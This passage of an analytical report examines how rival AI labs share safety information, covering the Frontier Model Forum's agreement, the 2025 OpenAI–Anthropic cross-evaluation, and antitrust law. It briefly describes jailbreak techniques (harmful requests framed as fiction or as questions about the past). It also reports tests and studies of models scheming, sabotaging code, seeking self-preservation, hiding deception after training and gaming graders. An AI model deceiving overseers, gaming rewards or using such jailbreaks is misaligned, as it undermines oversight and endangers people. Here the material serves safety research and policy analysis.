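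Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. The examples are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy. The Forum gives most of its attention to weapons and cyberattacks, but because the examples include autonomy, the agreement also covers at least some evidence about models acting without human direction.

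All three categories describe dangers. None mentions methods for making models safer, or evidence about which methods work.

### Nine covered uses

The agreement also lets recipients use shared information only for certain purposes, called covered uses, and the May brief lists nine of them.

| Covered use | What it lets a recipient do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build intelligence on attackers |
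| Safe development of models | Inform safety-specific development practices, including by generating synthetic data for fine-tuning against known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Plan procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks) |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
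| Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Write internal policies and compliance procedures on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in the recipient's own systems |

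Most of the descriptions include a phrase such as "for safety and security purposes only". A lab that received a rival's jailbreak could therefore use it to test its own model, but not to advertise that the rival's safeguards are weak.

### Training a research assistant on shared material

It is unclear whether a lab could use what it receives to train a research assistant. The agreement is not public, and the Forum's descriptions of the covered uses do not mention assistants. The agreement's definitions could be stricter or looser than those descriptions, so any answer is an inference.

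Training data is mentioned under only one covered use, safe development of models. Suppose lab A shares a jailbreak that hides a request for malware inside a short story. Lab B could have a model write thousands of variations, pair each with a suitable refusal, and fine-tune its own model on the pairs. B's model weights would then depend on A's discovery. Since the brief gives synthetic data as an example of a permitted use, the agreement cannot contain a blanket ban on training with material derived from shared information.

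The purpose in this example, though, is to make the trained model safer. An assistant trained on A's jailbreaks would instead learn how safeguards tend to fail so that it could give better research advice. The brief's description of safety research fits that purpose better, and it doesn't specify who or what may do the research. If a person at lab B may read shared jailbreaks to plan a study, it is hard to see why an assistant planning the same study could not.

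Confining the knowledge afterwards is harder. Someone who has read a shared document can at least try to keep it out of other projects, but a model fine-tuned on the document may draw on what it learned in any later task, including product development and research on making models more capable, which are not covered uses. B could reserve one assistant for safety work, but that would require a firm line between safety and capability research, and some work, such as scalable oversight, is both.

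B could instead give the assistant the shared documents when someone asks a safety question, without changing its weights. With access controls like those of OpenAI's data agent, B could restrict A's material to approved projects and remove it if the agreement ended. This seems the easier way to stay within the covered uses, although B would still have to control where the assistant's answers went.

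Permission to train would help only with information that had been shared. If B's assistant learned from every jailbreak A had shared, the two assistants would probably agree more about which safeguards are likely to break. They could still disagree about training against deception, because the log of A's failed attempt might never have qualified for sharing.

### What members have passed on

The Forum reported in its February update that members had shared information in all three categories. It mentioned security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". A repository is more useful to a research assistant than a single alert because it can show which kinds of attack recur and which are variations on an old one.

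The safety protocols are harder to fit into the three categories, because a protocol is a defence and none of the categories covers defences as such. Members may be sharing a fix together with the flaw it addresses, or they may be interpreting the categories broadly. A broad interpretation would help anyone hoping to share alignment methods, but the Forum has not described any protocol in enough detail to show which explanation is right.

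The Forum also used the agreement to develop resources for handling dual-use prompts, which can serve harmless or harmful ends. For example, a security engineer and a criminal might both ask a model how to exploit the same software flaw. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, and datasets for evaluating them. Sharing these involves more shared judgement than sharing a list of attacks, because someone had to decide what a good response looks like.

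In its May brief the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and reported that shared information had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gave no examples that an outsider could check. Neither the updates nor the annual report gives the number of jailbreaks exchanged, which members sent them, or how long recipients took to fix their models, and no independent measurement appears to exist. Safeguards still differed widely between members in July 2026, when FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for under $300, while those on models from Anthropic and OpenAI held. Such a gap can have many causes besides poor sharing.

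The members' most substantial public joint work on jailbreaks so far is the rating system described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could discover it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the system to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software vulnerabilities. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

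A common scale also makes it more likely that two labs' assistants will give the same evidence the same weight. A similar scale for failed alignment experiments might record how thoroughly the team tried to make the method work, but the Forum has published nothing like it.

### Sharing intelligence about copied models

The best-reported use of the channel concerns distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines this as training a second model on another model's outputs to replicate the first model's knowledge and capabilities. Developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation is adversarial when someone does it without the developer's permission.

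Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to extract results from US models in breach of their terms of service. The companies were concerned about Chinese competitors doing this.

The companies have a commercial reason to cooperate, because a firm that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing it and can undercut the original developer. They also have a safety reason, because a copy may reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI development, which state-linked attackers could then exploit. If developers release the copies openly, criminals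 can use them without safeguards.

Labs can sincerely hold both reasons, and having both helps explain why this exchange happened. A lab that describes how a copier disguised its accounts helps its rivals defend themselves but teaches them little about building a better model. Sharing a failed alignment method is less attractive because it saves a rival a month of computing time and, with no common adversary, the sender feels it gets little in return.

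Distillation also fits the agreement fairly well. Someone who creates accounts to copy a model against its terms of service is arguably gaining unauthorised access, which would count as a threat, and detecting it is a covered use. Yet the labs are evidently still worried about the legal position. Meserole told Congress, two months after the Bloomberg report, that clearer guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Just Security cites the lack of a coordinated response to distillation as an example of antitrust fears deterring useful cooperation. This is compatible with the Bloomberg report, since three companies can compare notes on suspicious accounts without agreeing on what to do about them.

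Distillation could make two labs' research assistants more alike. Lab A could let lab B train its own assistant on the answers A's assistant gives about which experiments are likely to work. B's assistant might then pick up expectations that no document records, but A would be giving a competitor some of the ability that makes its own model valuable. Nothing in the Forum's account of the agreement suggests that members do this.

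### The five items against the agreement

Only one of the five sample items clearly qualifies for sharing in full. The table gives the likely result for each, based on the Forum's published descriptions.

| Item | Closest category | Could a member share it? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on current models | Vulnerabilities | Yes, the Forum names jailbreaks as an example |
| A test result on an unreleased model | Capabilities of concern | Yes, if it concerns a danger such as weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy |
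| The record of a failed alignment method | Vulnerabilities, on a broad reading | Perhaps the flaw it revealed, probably not the whole record |
| A training codebase | None | No, apart from a security flaw in it |
| A planned release date | None | No |

Whether a member can share a test result through the Forum's channel depends on what the test measured. The ability to plan a cyberattack from start to finish is a capability of concern, and the published descriptions do not exclude results from unreleased models. A score showing that a model flatters its users less than its predecessor would probably not qualify. Members have also considered withholding some results about dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private to the lab. A member could therefore decide that a result was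 eligible for sharing and still not send it.

The failed method is the hardest case. In the first section's hypothetical, training against deception taught the model to hide it better. A model that deceives people undetected has a weakness that compromises its safety, so the finding fits the literal definition of a vulnerability. It might also count as evidence about autonomy. But the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities are all things an attacker could do to a model or exploit in it, and here there is no attacker. Lab A's lawyers could reasonably read the vulnerability category either way.

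If they took the broad reading, lab A could warn the other members that models trained in this way may hide deception. The warning would make lab B less confident that the method works, but B would also want to know how big the model was, how long A trained it, which variants A tried and how A discovered the deception. B would need some of these details to understand the flaw, but the rest describe A's research process, and A would have a weaker case for including them. So B's assistant might receive the conclusion without enough detail to judge how far to trust it.

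A failure that revealed no danger would be even less likely to qualify for sharing. If a method to reduce sycophancy had no effect, there would be no new flaw to report, although the result would still be useful to a rival considering the same experiment. Many negative results are presumably of this kind.

The exception for the codebase is small. A lab could report that a widely used training library contained a security hole, but it would keep the rest of the code private. The release date fits no category and would serve none of the nine uses, although a lab could hint at it by warning others about an unreleased model.

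### The case for a narrow channel

The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the agreement narrow. Its main argument is that a well-defined set of risks brings together the teams working on them and gives those teams information they can act on. Under a vague mandate, it says, members may send so much material without context that recipients cannot find what matters, or an important warning may reach nobody because no one is responsible for receiving it. Meserole made the same point to Congress in recommending that channels concentrate on "signal rather than volume".

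The Forum also argues that companies will keep taking part only if it is safe to do so, and that sharing quickly loses its value when members fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting to government, and it told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it takes no part in such reporting. Narrow categories also make it easier to keep intellectual property out of the exchange and to comply with antitrust law. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security-related information companies may share under antitrust and export control law. If labs are unsure about sharing security information, they will be more hesitant to share research methods, where the benefit to a competitor is easier to see.

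One objection to the agreement is that its focus on attacks and dangerous capabilities leaves out much of what labs learn about making models safe. The Forum's general definition of information sharing is broader, referring to "safety-relevant knowledge" and including findings and lessons learned. The brief also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and early warning signs that are not serious enough for a formal incident report. A training run that produced a slightly deceptive model could be such a warning sign, but a record of how the team tried and failed to correct it would have no obvious place among the agreement's three categories.

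The Forum also considers alignment one of its concerns. In January 2026 it published an issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, the question of whether people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A public brief can set out what members are willing to say openly, but it is a poor substitute for the experiment logs behind it.

The argument about volume seems weaker when the reader is an AI model. A security team can't read ten thousand logs to find the three that matter, but an AI research assistant can search them when a relevant question comes up. Chen and colleagues' agents seemed to benefit from reading one another's failures. The logs would still need enough context for an assistant to judge them, and adding that context takes time, which already discourages labs from writing up failures.

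The argument about participation is harder to answer. Most labs face the same attackers, so each gains from a shared list of jailbreaks. But some labs run more alignment experiments than others, and the lab with the largest research programme could expect to give more than it received. It might accept this if it thought a rival's unsafe model would hurt everyone, or if members agreed to exchange records of similar value. Otherwise, a requirement to share negative results could drive out the member with the most to contribute, and the others would also lose the jailbreaks it reports.

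If the members wanted to share negative results, they might not have to change much of the agreement. Safety research and improving the safe development of models are already covered uses. The main obstacle is the list of categories, which the members would have to expand to include evidence about whether safety methods work.

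## Joint tests, joint papers and joint announcements between rival labs

Rival labs can also work together without going through the Forum. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this allows deeper collaboration, with binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. For example, labs could exchange alignment methods, which Felstead expects would save them from repeating one another's work. The collaboration on public record so far is more modest. Two labs have tested each other's models, researchers linked to rival companies have collaborated on a paper, and companies have issued joint statements.

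### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested those four OpenAI models. All six models were already on the market. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public API, which any paying developer can use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

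The 2025 agreement gave each company only slightly more access than a customer gets. A lab can study a rival's released models without any agreement, as Anthropic's researchers do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026), a sequel to an earlier study of models from across the industry, describes frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. The agreement added relaxed safeguards and each company's consent to public criticism by its main rival.

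OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | Whether a model keeps to its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | Perfect scores at keeping a password secret, level with o3; slightly ahead of o3 when instructions conflicted |
| Jailbreaking | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and a separate test with a maths tutor | Generally robust, but slightly behind o3 and o4-mini on the forbidden questions |
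| Hallucination | Factual questions, with browsing restricted | Refused as many as 70% of questions, and had low accuracy on those they answered |
| Scheming | Whether a model deceives people or works against its instructions | Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

OpenAI cautioned that these comparisons were not like-for-like. Its testers had found the prompts for the instruction-conflict test by attacking particular models, then reused them on others, so a model with different weaknesses could look stronger than it was.

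An assistant that saw only the jailbreak score would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Claude's safeguards. An automatic grader rated how harmful each answer was, and the score was the average of 1 − badness over the most harmful tenth of attempts. The Claude models scored lower, but when OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grader errors. The grader often marked an answer as a failure when a model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing, and it made this mistake more often with Claude.

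OpenAI found that Claude would sometimes answer a harmful question if it was rephrased as a question about the past, such as how people used to do something. o3 resisted this more often. The Claude models also failed on a few undisguised harmful requests, and they seemed to resist some requests in rarely used languages only because they did not understand them.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, support for human misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's models. Anthropic had concerns about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

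Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the companies had hoped to find problems their own tests had missed. OpenAI said the exercise mostly confirmed what it already knew. Anthropic's results matched OpenAI's earlier finding that reasoning models were more robust, and OpenAI was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic identified. OpenAI valued the less familiar scenarios, such as a set called "Spirituality & Gratitude", because they tested its models outside its usual benchmarks. It also learned that the tests were fairly easy to run on a rival's model and that shared software and standards would make the next round easier.

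VentureBeat noted that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks. The labs reached this general conclusion with separately designed tests, although there were exceptions. In the maths tutor test, for example, where the user tries to make the tutor give away the answer, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with it.

The exercise shared the main results and some of the methods behind them, but it did much less to reconcile the priors of the labs' research assistants. The results were new public evidence, which in the earlier worked example moves both assistants' odds by the same factor and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Closing the gap would take older, private evidence. Anthropic learned that o3 was better at resisting questions about the past, but to fix Claude it would also want to know how OpenAI had trained o3 to do that and which attempts had failed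 first.

### Released models only

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the labs may have limited their work to released models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Neither lab appears to have confirmed this.

Some evidence supports the suggestion. Felstead quotes a 2024 submission in which Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination are allowed under antitrust law. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane was speaking a year after the exercise and about other work, so his statement is weak evidence of what either company's lawyers advised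 in 2025.

There are also simpler explanations for testing released models. A released model has a public API and stays fairly stable, whereas an unreleased one may change during testing. Testing an unreleased model would also give a competitor an early look at the next product. Any of these reasons would have been enough without antitrust law, and the companies may have had several.

A second round of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic would also have excluded unreleased models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on talks between the companies in 2026. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the main terms. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial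 models, and both promised not to keep the other's data.

The promise about data presumably made it harder for either company to use the tests to copy the other's model. If it covered Claude's answers, it would also have barred OpenAI from storing thousands of them for its research assistant to search or train on, though OpenAI's staff could still have remembered and written up their conclusions about Claude.

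OpenAI and Anthropic's proposed deal to test each other's AI seems to have fallen through. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that it reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, since Ehsan writes for an investment site and relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting. The two companies do not appear to have published a second cross-evaluation as of early December 2026.

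Ehsan also offers a reason a lab might refuse cross-testing even if it believed in the idea. If a rival warns a lab in writing that its model is dangerous and the lab releases it anyway, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar to cross-testing, said the liability in such a case "would be enormous". This could also help explain the limit to released models, because a lab warned before release can still decide not to ship the model. But a lab that keeps selling a model after a warning also takes a legal risk, so the limit would not remove the problem.

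### Joint papers

Co-authors have to agree on how to run an experiment and what the results mean, so a joint paper can share more about methods than a set of test scores can. But many joint papers pair a lab with an organisation that doesn't compete with it, so they aren't examples of sharing between rivals.

The study by Lynch and colleagues, for example, has authors at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A lab may find it easier to share some of its internal records with such a partner than with a rival. It could let an independent testing organisation study versions of one model from different stages of training, to see whether later versions tried harder to satisfy whatever graded them.

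Nobody could find such a trend by testing only the finished model that customers use. If the partners published their work, other labs could repeat the procedure on their own training runs and their assistants could read the finding, but the labs wouldn't get the models.

Researchers from rival labs could also write a theory paper without showing one another their companies' training logs. They might, for example, try to explain which habits a model picks up during reinforcement learning and how the variety of its training affects this.

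Suppose a lab can run 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works in only one environment has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if the lab spreads the attempts evenly over 10 environments, but only 10 chances if it spreads them over 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could succeed in all 10,000 attempts either way, so greater variety gives that strategy a larger advantage over the narrow trick.

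A theory of this kind could indirectly help reconcile priors. Two assistants can read the same experiment and weigh it differently, and a shared theory of training would give them a common basis for deciding how much they can infer about one training run from a result in another.

Co-authors from rival labs might also learn things from one another that they leave out of the paper. People who work on a theory together have to explain why they find an assumption plausible, and a lab employee's reasons often come from experience inside the company. Some tacit judgement could pass between labs this way, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements, but it would reach a lab's assistant only if someone wrote it down.

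One published collaboration between AI companies needed no internal data. According to Anthropic, participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many scenarios, and so did some models from the same company. The work also exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the written specification of how a model should behave. Any lab could use the findings to improve its own specification, but could not learn from them what either company had tried before.

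### Joint announcements

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

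The announcement was partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the labs coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

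The companies must have exchanged at least a little information to draft a common statement. Each knew before the public did that the other's researchers had found something, and they could agree on a description of it. Nothing in the statement indicates that they compared methods or even that they found the same weaknesses. Both had reported to the government, so officials may have been better placed than either company to compare the findings.

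Knowing that a discovery exists helps a researcher, even without the details. Two teams have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so an assistant deciding whether to look for such weaknesses should now expect a better chance of success. But it would not know which algorithms to examine or which approaches had wasted the teams' time. The companies have a strong reason to withhold those details, since they would also help an attacker. A failed alignment method would usually be much less dangerous to share, so this secrecy does not show that labs would refuse to share records of failed methods.

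Other announcements have disclosed even less. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. The letter showed that the companies shared a forecast, but it gave them no means of exchanging the evidence behind it.

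Signatories of the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted in November 2026, promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six countries and ten companies among the signatories. Three of the companies, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and the other seven, including Mistral AI and Cohere, do not. Google, Meta and Amazon are not on the list. If the signatories keep their promise, warnings could eventually reach developers that the Forum's channel does not.

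The Call sets no deadlines, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists faster sharing of such alerts among the goals that participants in the Paris talks supported. No alert under the Call appears to be public yet. An alert would normally describe something that had gone wrong with a model, such as an attack on an outside system, so a training method that had no effect would not trigger one.

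### Which of the five items has passed

Outside the Forum's channel, the jailbreak is the only one of the five sample items that labs are clearly known to have shared directly. OpenAI printed examples and described how questions about the past got round Claude's safeguards. The technique was not secret, since the test drew on a published library of attacks, but Anthropic learned how well it worked on its own models.

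The cryptography statement shared a test result on unreleased models. It disclosed that models at both companies had helped to find weaknesses, but gave no score, method or model names.

No lab is publicly known to have given another its record of a failed alignment method or its training codebase. The 2025 reports showed where each company's models misbehaved, which is evidence that their safety training was incomplete, but the reports did not list the methods the companies had tried and dropped. OpenAI did not need Anthropic's code for the cross-evaluation because it used its own internal tools with few changes.

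There is also no sign that a lab has told a rival its planned release dates. GPT-5 came out after the 2025 tests and before the reports, and nothing published suggests that Anthropic knew the date in advance. The cryptography statement did include a shared timetable, in which both companies said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. This timetable is for security, but it shows that labs can find a reason to coordinate dates when the subject is narrow enough.

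An optimist could see these projects as a start. In 2025 two labs tested each other's models and published unflattering results without obvious harm to either. In December 2026 the same two labs agreed on a public account of a dangerous discovery within days of the government's first warning. Each project gives people at rival labs practice in working together and some idea of whom to trust. The missing material might follow once lawyers have approved a few precedents.

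A sceptic would point out that almost everything in the record was finished, selected for publication and safe for the companies to disclose. The one attempt to make cross-testing binding apparently failed, even though it would not have required access to unreleased models. On this reading, labs cooperate when a joint result makes both look responsible, and more such projects would produce more polished results but no access to the experiment logs.

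The public record fits both readings, partly because outsiders see only what the labs publish, and labs could have exchanged failed results privately. But the sceptic explains the evidence so far better, since negative results are missing from every kind of direct exchange and the later projects did not add them. A joint paper in which two labs compared the alignment methods that had failed for each of them would be strong evidence for the optimist's view.

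## When antitrust law forbids competitors to exchange information

No lab is publicly known to have given a rival its record of a failed alignment method, and antitrust law is one possible reason. US antitrust law allows competitors to share technical information unless the exchange weakens competition between them. Whether it does depends on the industry, the information and what the recipients do with it.

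### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the basic US law against cartels, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court observed that this cannot be taken literally, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore strike down only agreements that restrain competition unreasonably.

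A violation of section 1 requires an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to postpone a model, or that publishes the log of a failed experiment, has made no agreement with a rival. Two labs that merely behave alike have not violated section 1 either, although a court may infer a secret agreement if they have also been exchanging information.

Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are generally illegal *per se* (in themselves). Courts condemn them without studying their effects, and fair prices are no defence. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and a private party that wins can usually recover three times its losses.

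### How courts judge an exchange of information

Companies can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), which involved 18 makers of cardboard boxes that shipped about 90% of the boxes from plants in the southeastern United States. When a competitor asked, each firm would usually reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and it expected the same in return. Although the exchanges were irregular and any firm could stop at any time, the Court held that the expectation of reciprocity was enough to make an agreement. It also found that the exchanges had kept prices within a narrow range, even though prices were falling overall.

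The three dissenting justices accepted that there was an agreement but saw too little proof of harm in a market with 51 producers, where a newcomer needed only $50,000 to $75,000 to start. Justice Fortas, who sided with the majority, pointed to evidence that some firms had cut prices sharply during periods when they stopped exchanging price information.

The judgment left it unclear whether exchanging prices was illegal per se. The Supreme Court later decided that it was not, and in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) it explained that such exchanges can make markets either more or less competitive. Courts should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

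In *Todd v. Exxon Corp*, Sotomayor (2001) applied that test to the exchange of salary information. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, had sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that employed 80–90% of the industry's workforce. According to the complaint, the companies surveyed one another's pay in detail and met at least three times a year to discuss current and future salary budgets. Todd claimed that this saved Exxon $20 million a year in salaries. A lower court had dismissed the case, but Sotomayor, then a federal appeals judge, revived it without deciding whether the allegations were true.

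The opinion sets out what makes an exchange suspect.

| Factor | More suspect | Less suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A few firms with similar products | Many firms, or products that are hard to compare |
| Age of the data | Current prices and future plans | Past data |
| Detail | Particular companies, customers or deals | Industry averages |
| Publicity | Only the competitors see the data | Buyers, workers or the public see it too |
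| Recipients | People who set prices or pay, and who meet often | People who use the data for something else |

The oil companies had sent their data through a consulting firm, which compiled it before passing it on. This did not protect them, because a company could ask for figures covering as few as three competitors. They had also made different jobs comparable by matching them to 155 reference positions at Chevron. Sotomayor treated this as a reason for suspicion, since firms can coordinate more easily when they can compare what they buy or sell.

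The market factor counts against AI labs because there are fewer leading labs than there were box makers or oil companies in these cases, and public benchmarks make their models fairly easy to compare. But Sotomayor also wrote that even powerful companies escape liability unless the exchange itself has suspicious features, so the labs' liability depends mostly on what they share.

The box makers' case could also apply to the informal contacts through which some safety knowledge already spreads. If managers at two labs encouraged their researchers to share tips and expected tips in return, a court could find an agreement even without a written one. To find a violation, it would still have to find that the tips harmed competition.

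### Why safety is not a defence in itself

The Supreme Court has rejected a safety defense similar to the one labs might offer for an exchange that restrained competition but prevented a catastrophe. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to compete for work on price. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation and could discuss fees only afterwards. The society argued that bidding wars would tempt engineers to cut corners, leading to unsafe buildings.

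The U.S. Supreme Court did not consider whether this was true. It explained that under the rule of reason, courts consider only an agreement's effect on competition, and that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public. It called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the law. An industry that needs an exemption has to ask Congress for one.

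Safety can still help a company's case if the company argues that an agreement improves products without reducing competition. The Court counted safety and quality among the things that competition improves, and it accepted in a footnote that courts have upheld some restraints on how companies market a product when the restraints served to protect the public and had no anticompetitive effect. Two labs could therefore argue that exchanging jailbreaks gives customers better products while the labs go on competing. They could not defend an agreement to compete less by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. Supporters of a joint slowdown need that second argument, which the next section discusses.

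### The carmakers and pollution control

The closest precedent for sharing safety technology is an antitrust case that grew out of smog in Los Angeles. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and their trade group, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Pop History Dig, the department accused them of conspiring since 1953 to prevent and delay devices that reduce pollution from cars.

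The companies had signed a cross-licensing agreement in 1955 to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. This looks like the kind of cooperation that advocates of AI safety recommend. The government claimed that the companies had also agreed not to compete on pollution control and to install new devices only on agreed dates. It alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California's regulators that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models.

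California required new cars to carry such devices once the state had approved two that worked. In 1964 it approved several from companies outside the car industry, and the carmakers then fitted their own to the 1966 models. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported the government's view that the carmakers did so only because outsiders had developed similar devices. In its suit, the government also accused the carmakers of using the licensing agreement to limit what they paid outside inventors for patents.

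The companies denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. They settled without admitting guilt or paying a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California entered the judgment on 29 October 1969, according to its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The settlement prohibited the companies from sharing confidential information on emission-control technology, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). It also barred them from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

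Because the companies settled, the court never ruled on whether they had delayed anything. A later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, did not resolve the question either, because the plaintiffs conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. The settled case is therefore better evidence of what worries antitrust enforcers than of what the companies did.

They worried about the combination of shared technology and alleged promises not to compete. Few drivers would pay more for cleaner exhaust, so most of the pressure on carmakers came from regulators. A company that proved a device worked would have led regulators to impose a costly requirement on the whole industry, itself included. If all the companies shared their progress and introduced devices together, none could embarrass the others by doing so first. AI labs could face a similar temptation with a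 safety technique that works but makes models slower or more expensive to run.

Even without a promise to delay, a duty to share can weaken a lab's incentive to do research. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop. A lab would develop it if having it first brought $15 million in extra sales, but not if it had to give the method to rivals immediately and the extra sales fell to $3 million. If five labs split the cost equally, however, each would pay $2 million, so they might develop the method together even if each gained only $3 million. As these invented figures illustrate, sharing can either speed up or slow down safety research, which is why courts look at the details.

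Sharing records of past experiments is less of a problem in this respect, because the labs have already paid for the experiments. A single exchange of old logs would change future incentives only if the labs expected to repeat it. But keeping two research assistants' priors close together would require regular exchanges, and a permanent agreement to share everything would be more like the carmakers' agreement.

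### The guidance that the agencies withdrew

Companies used to have more help in judging these risks. In statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC described a safety zone for surveys of prices and pay. They would not normally challenge a survey if it met these conditions:

- a third party managed it
- the data were more than three months old
- each published figure drew on at least five contributors, none of whom supplied more than 25% of it
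- nobody could work out from the figures what a particular contributor had reported.

Lawyers in other industries relied on these numbers too. An exchange outside the zone was not automatically illegal, but its participants lost the assurance.

The zone would not have been much use for reconciling priors. Two labs could not have met its conditions by themselves, because it required at least five contributors. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum could have met them, provided that none contributed more than a quarter of the experiments behind any figure. But they would have learned only averaged results, such as that seven of ten attempts at a method had failed, without the details that an assistant needs to weigh each result.

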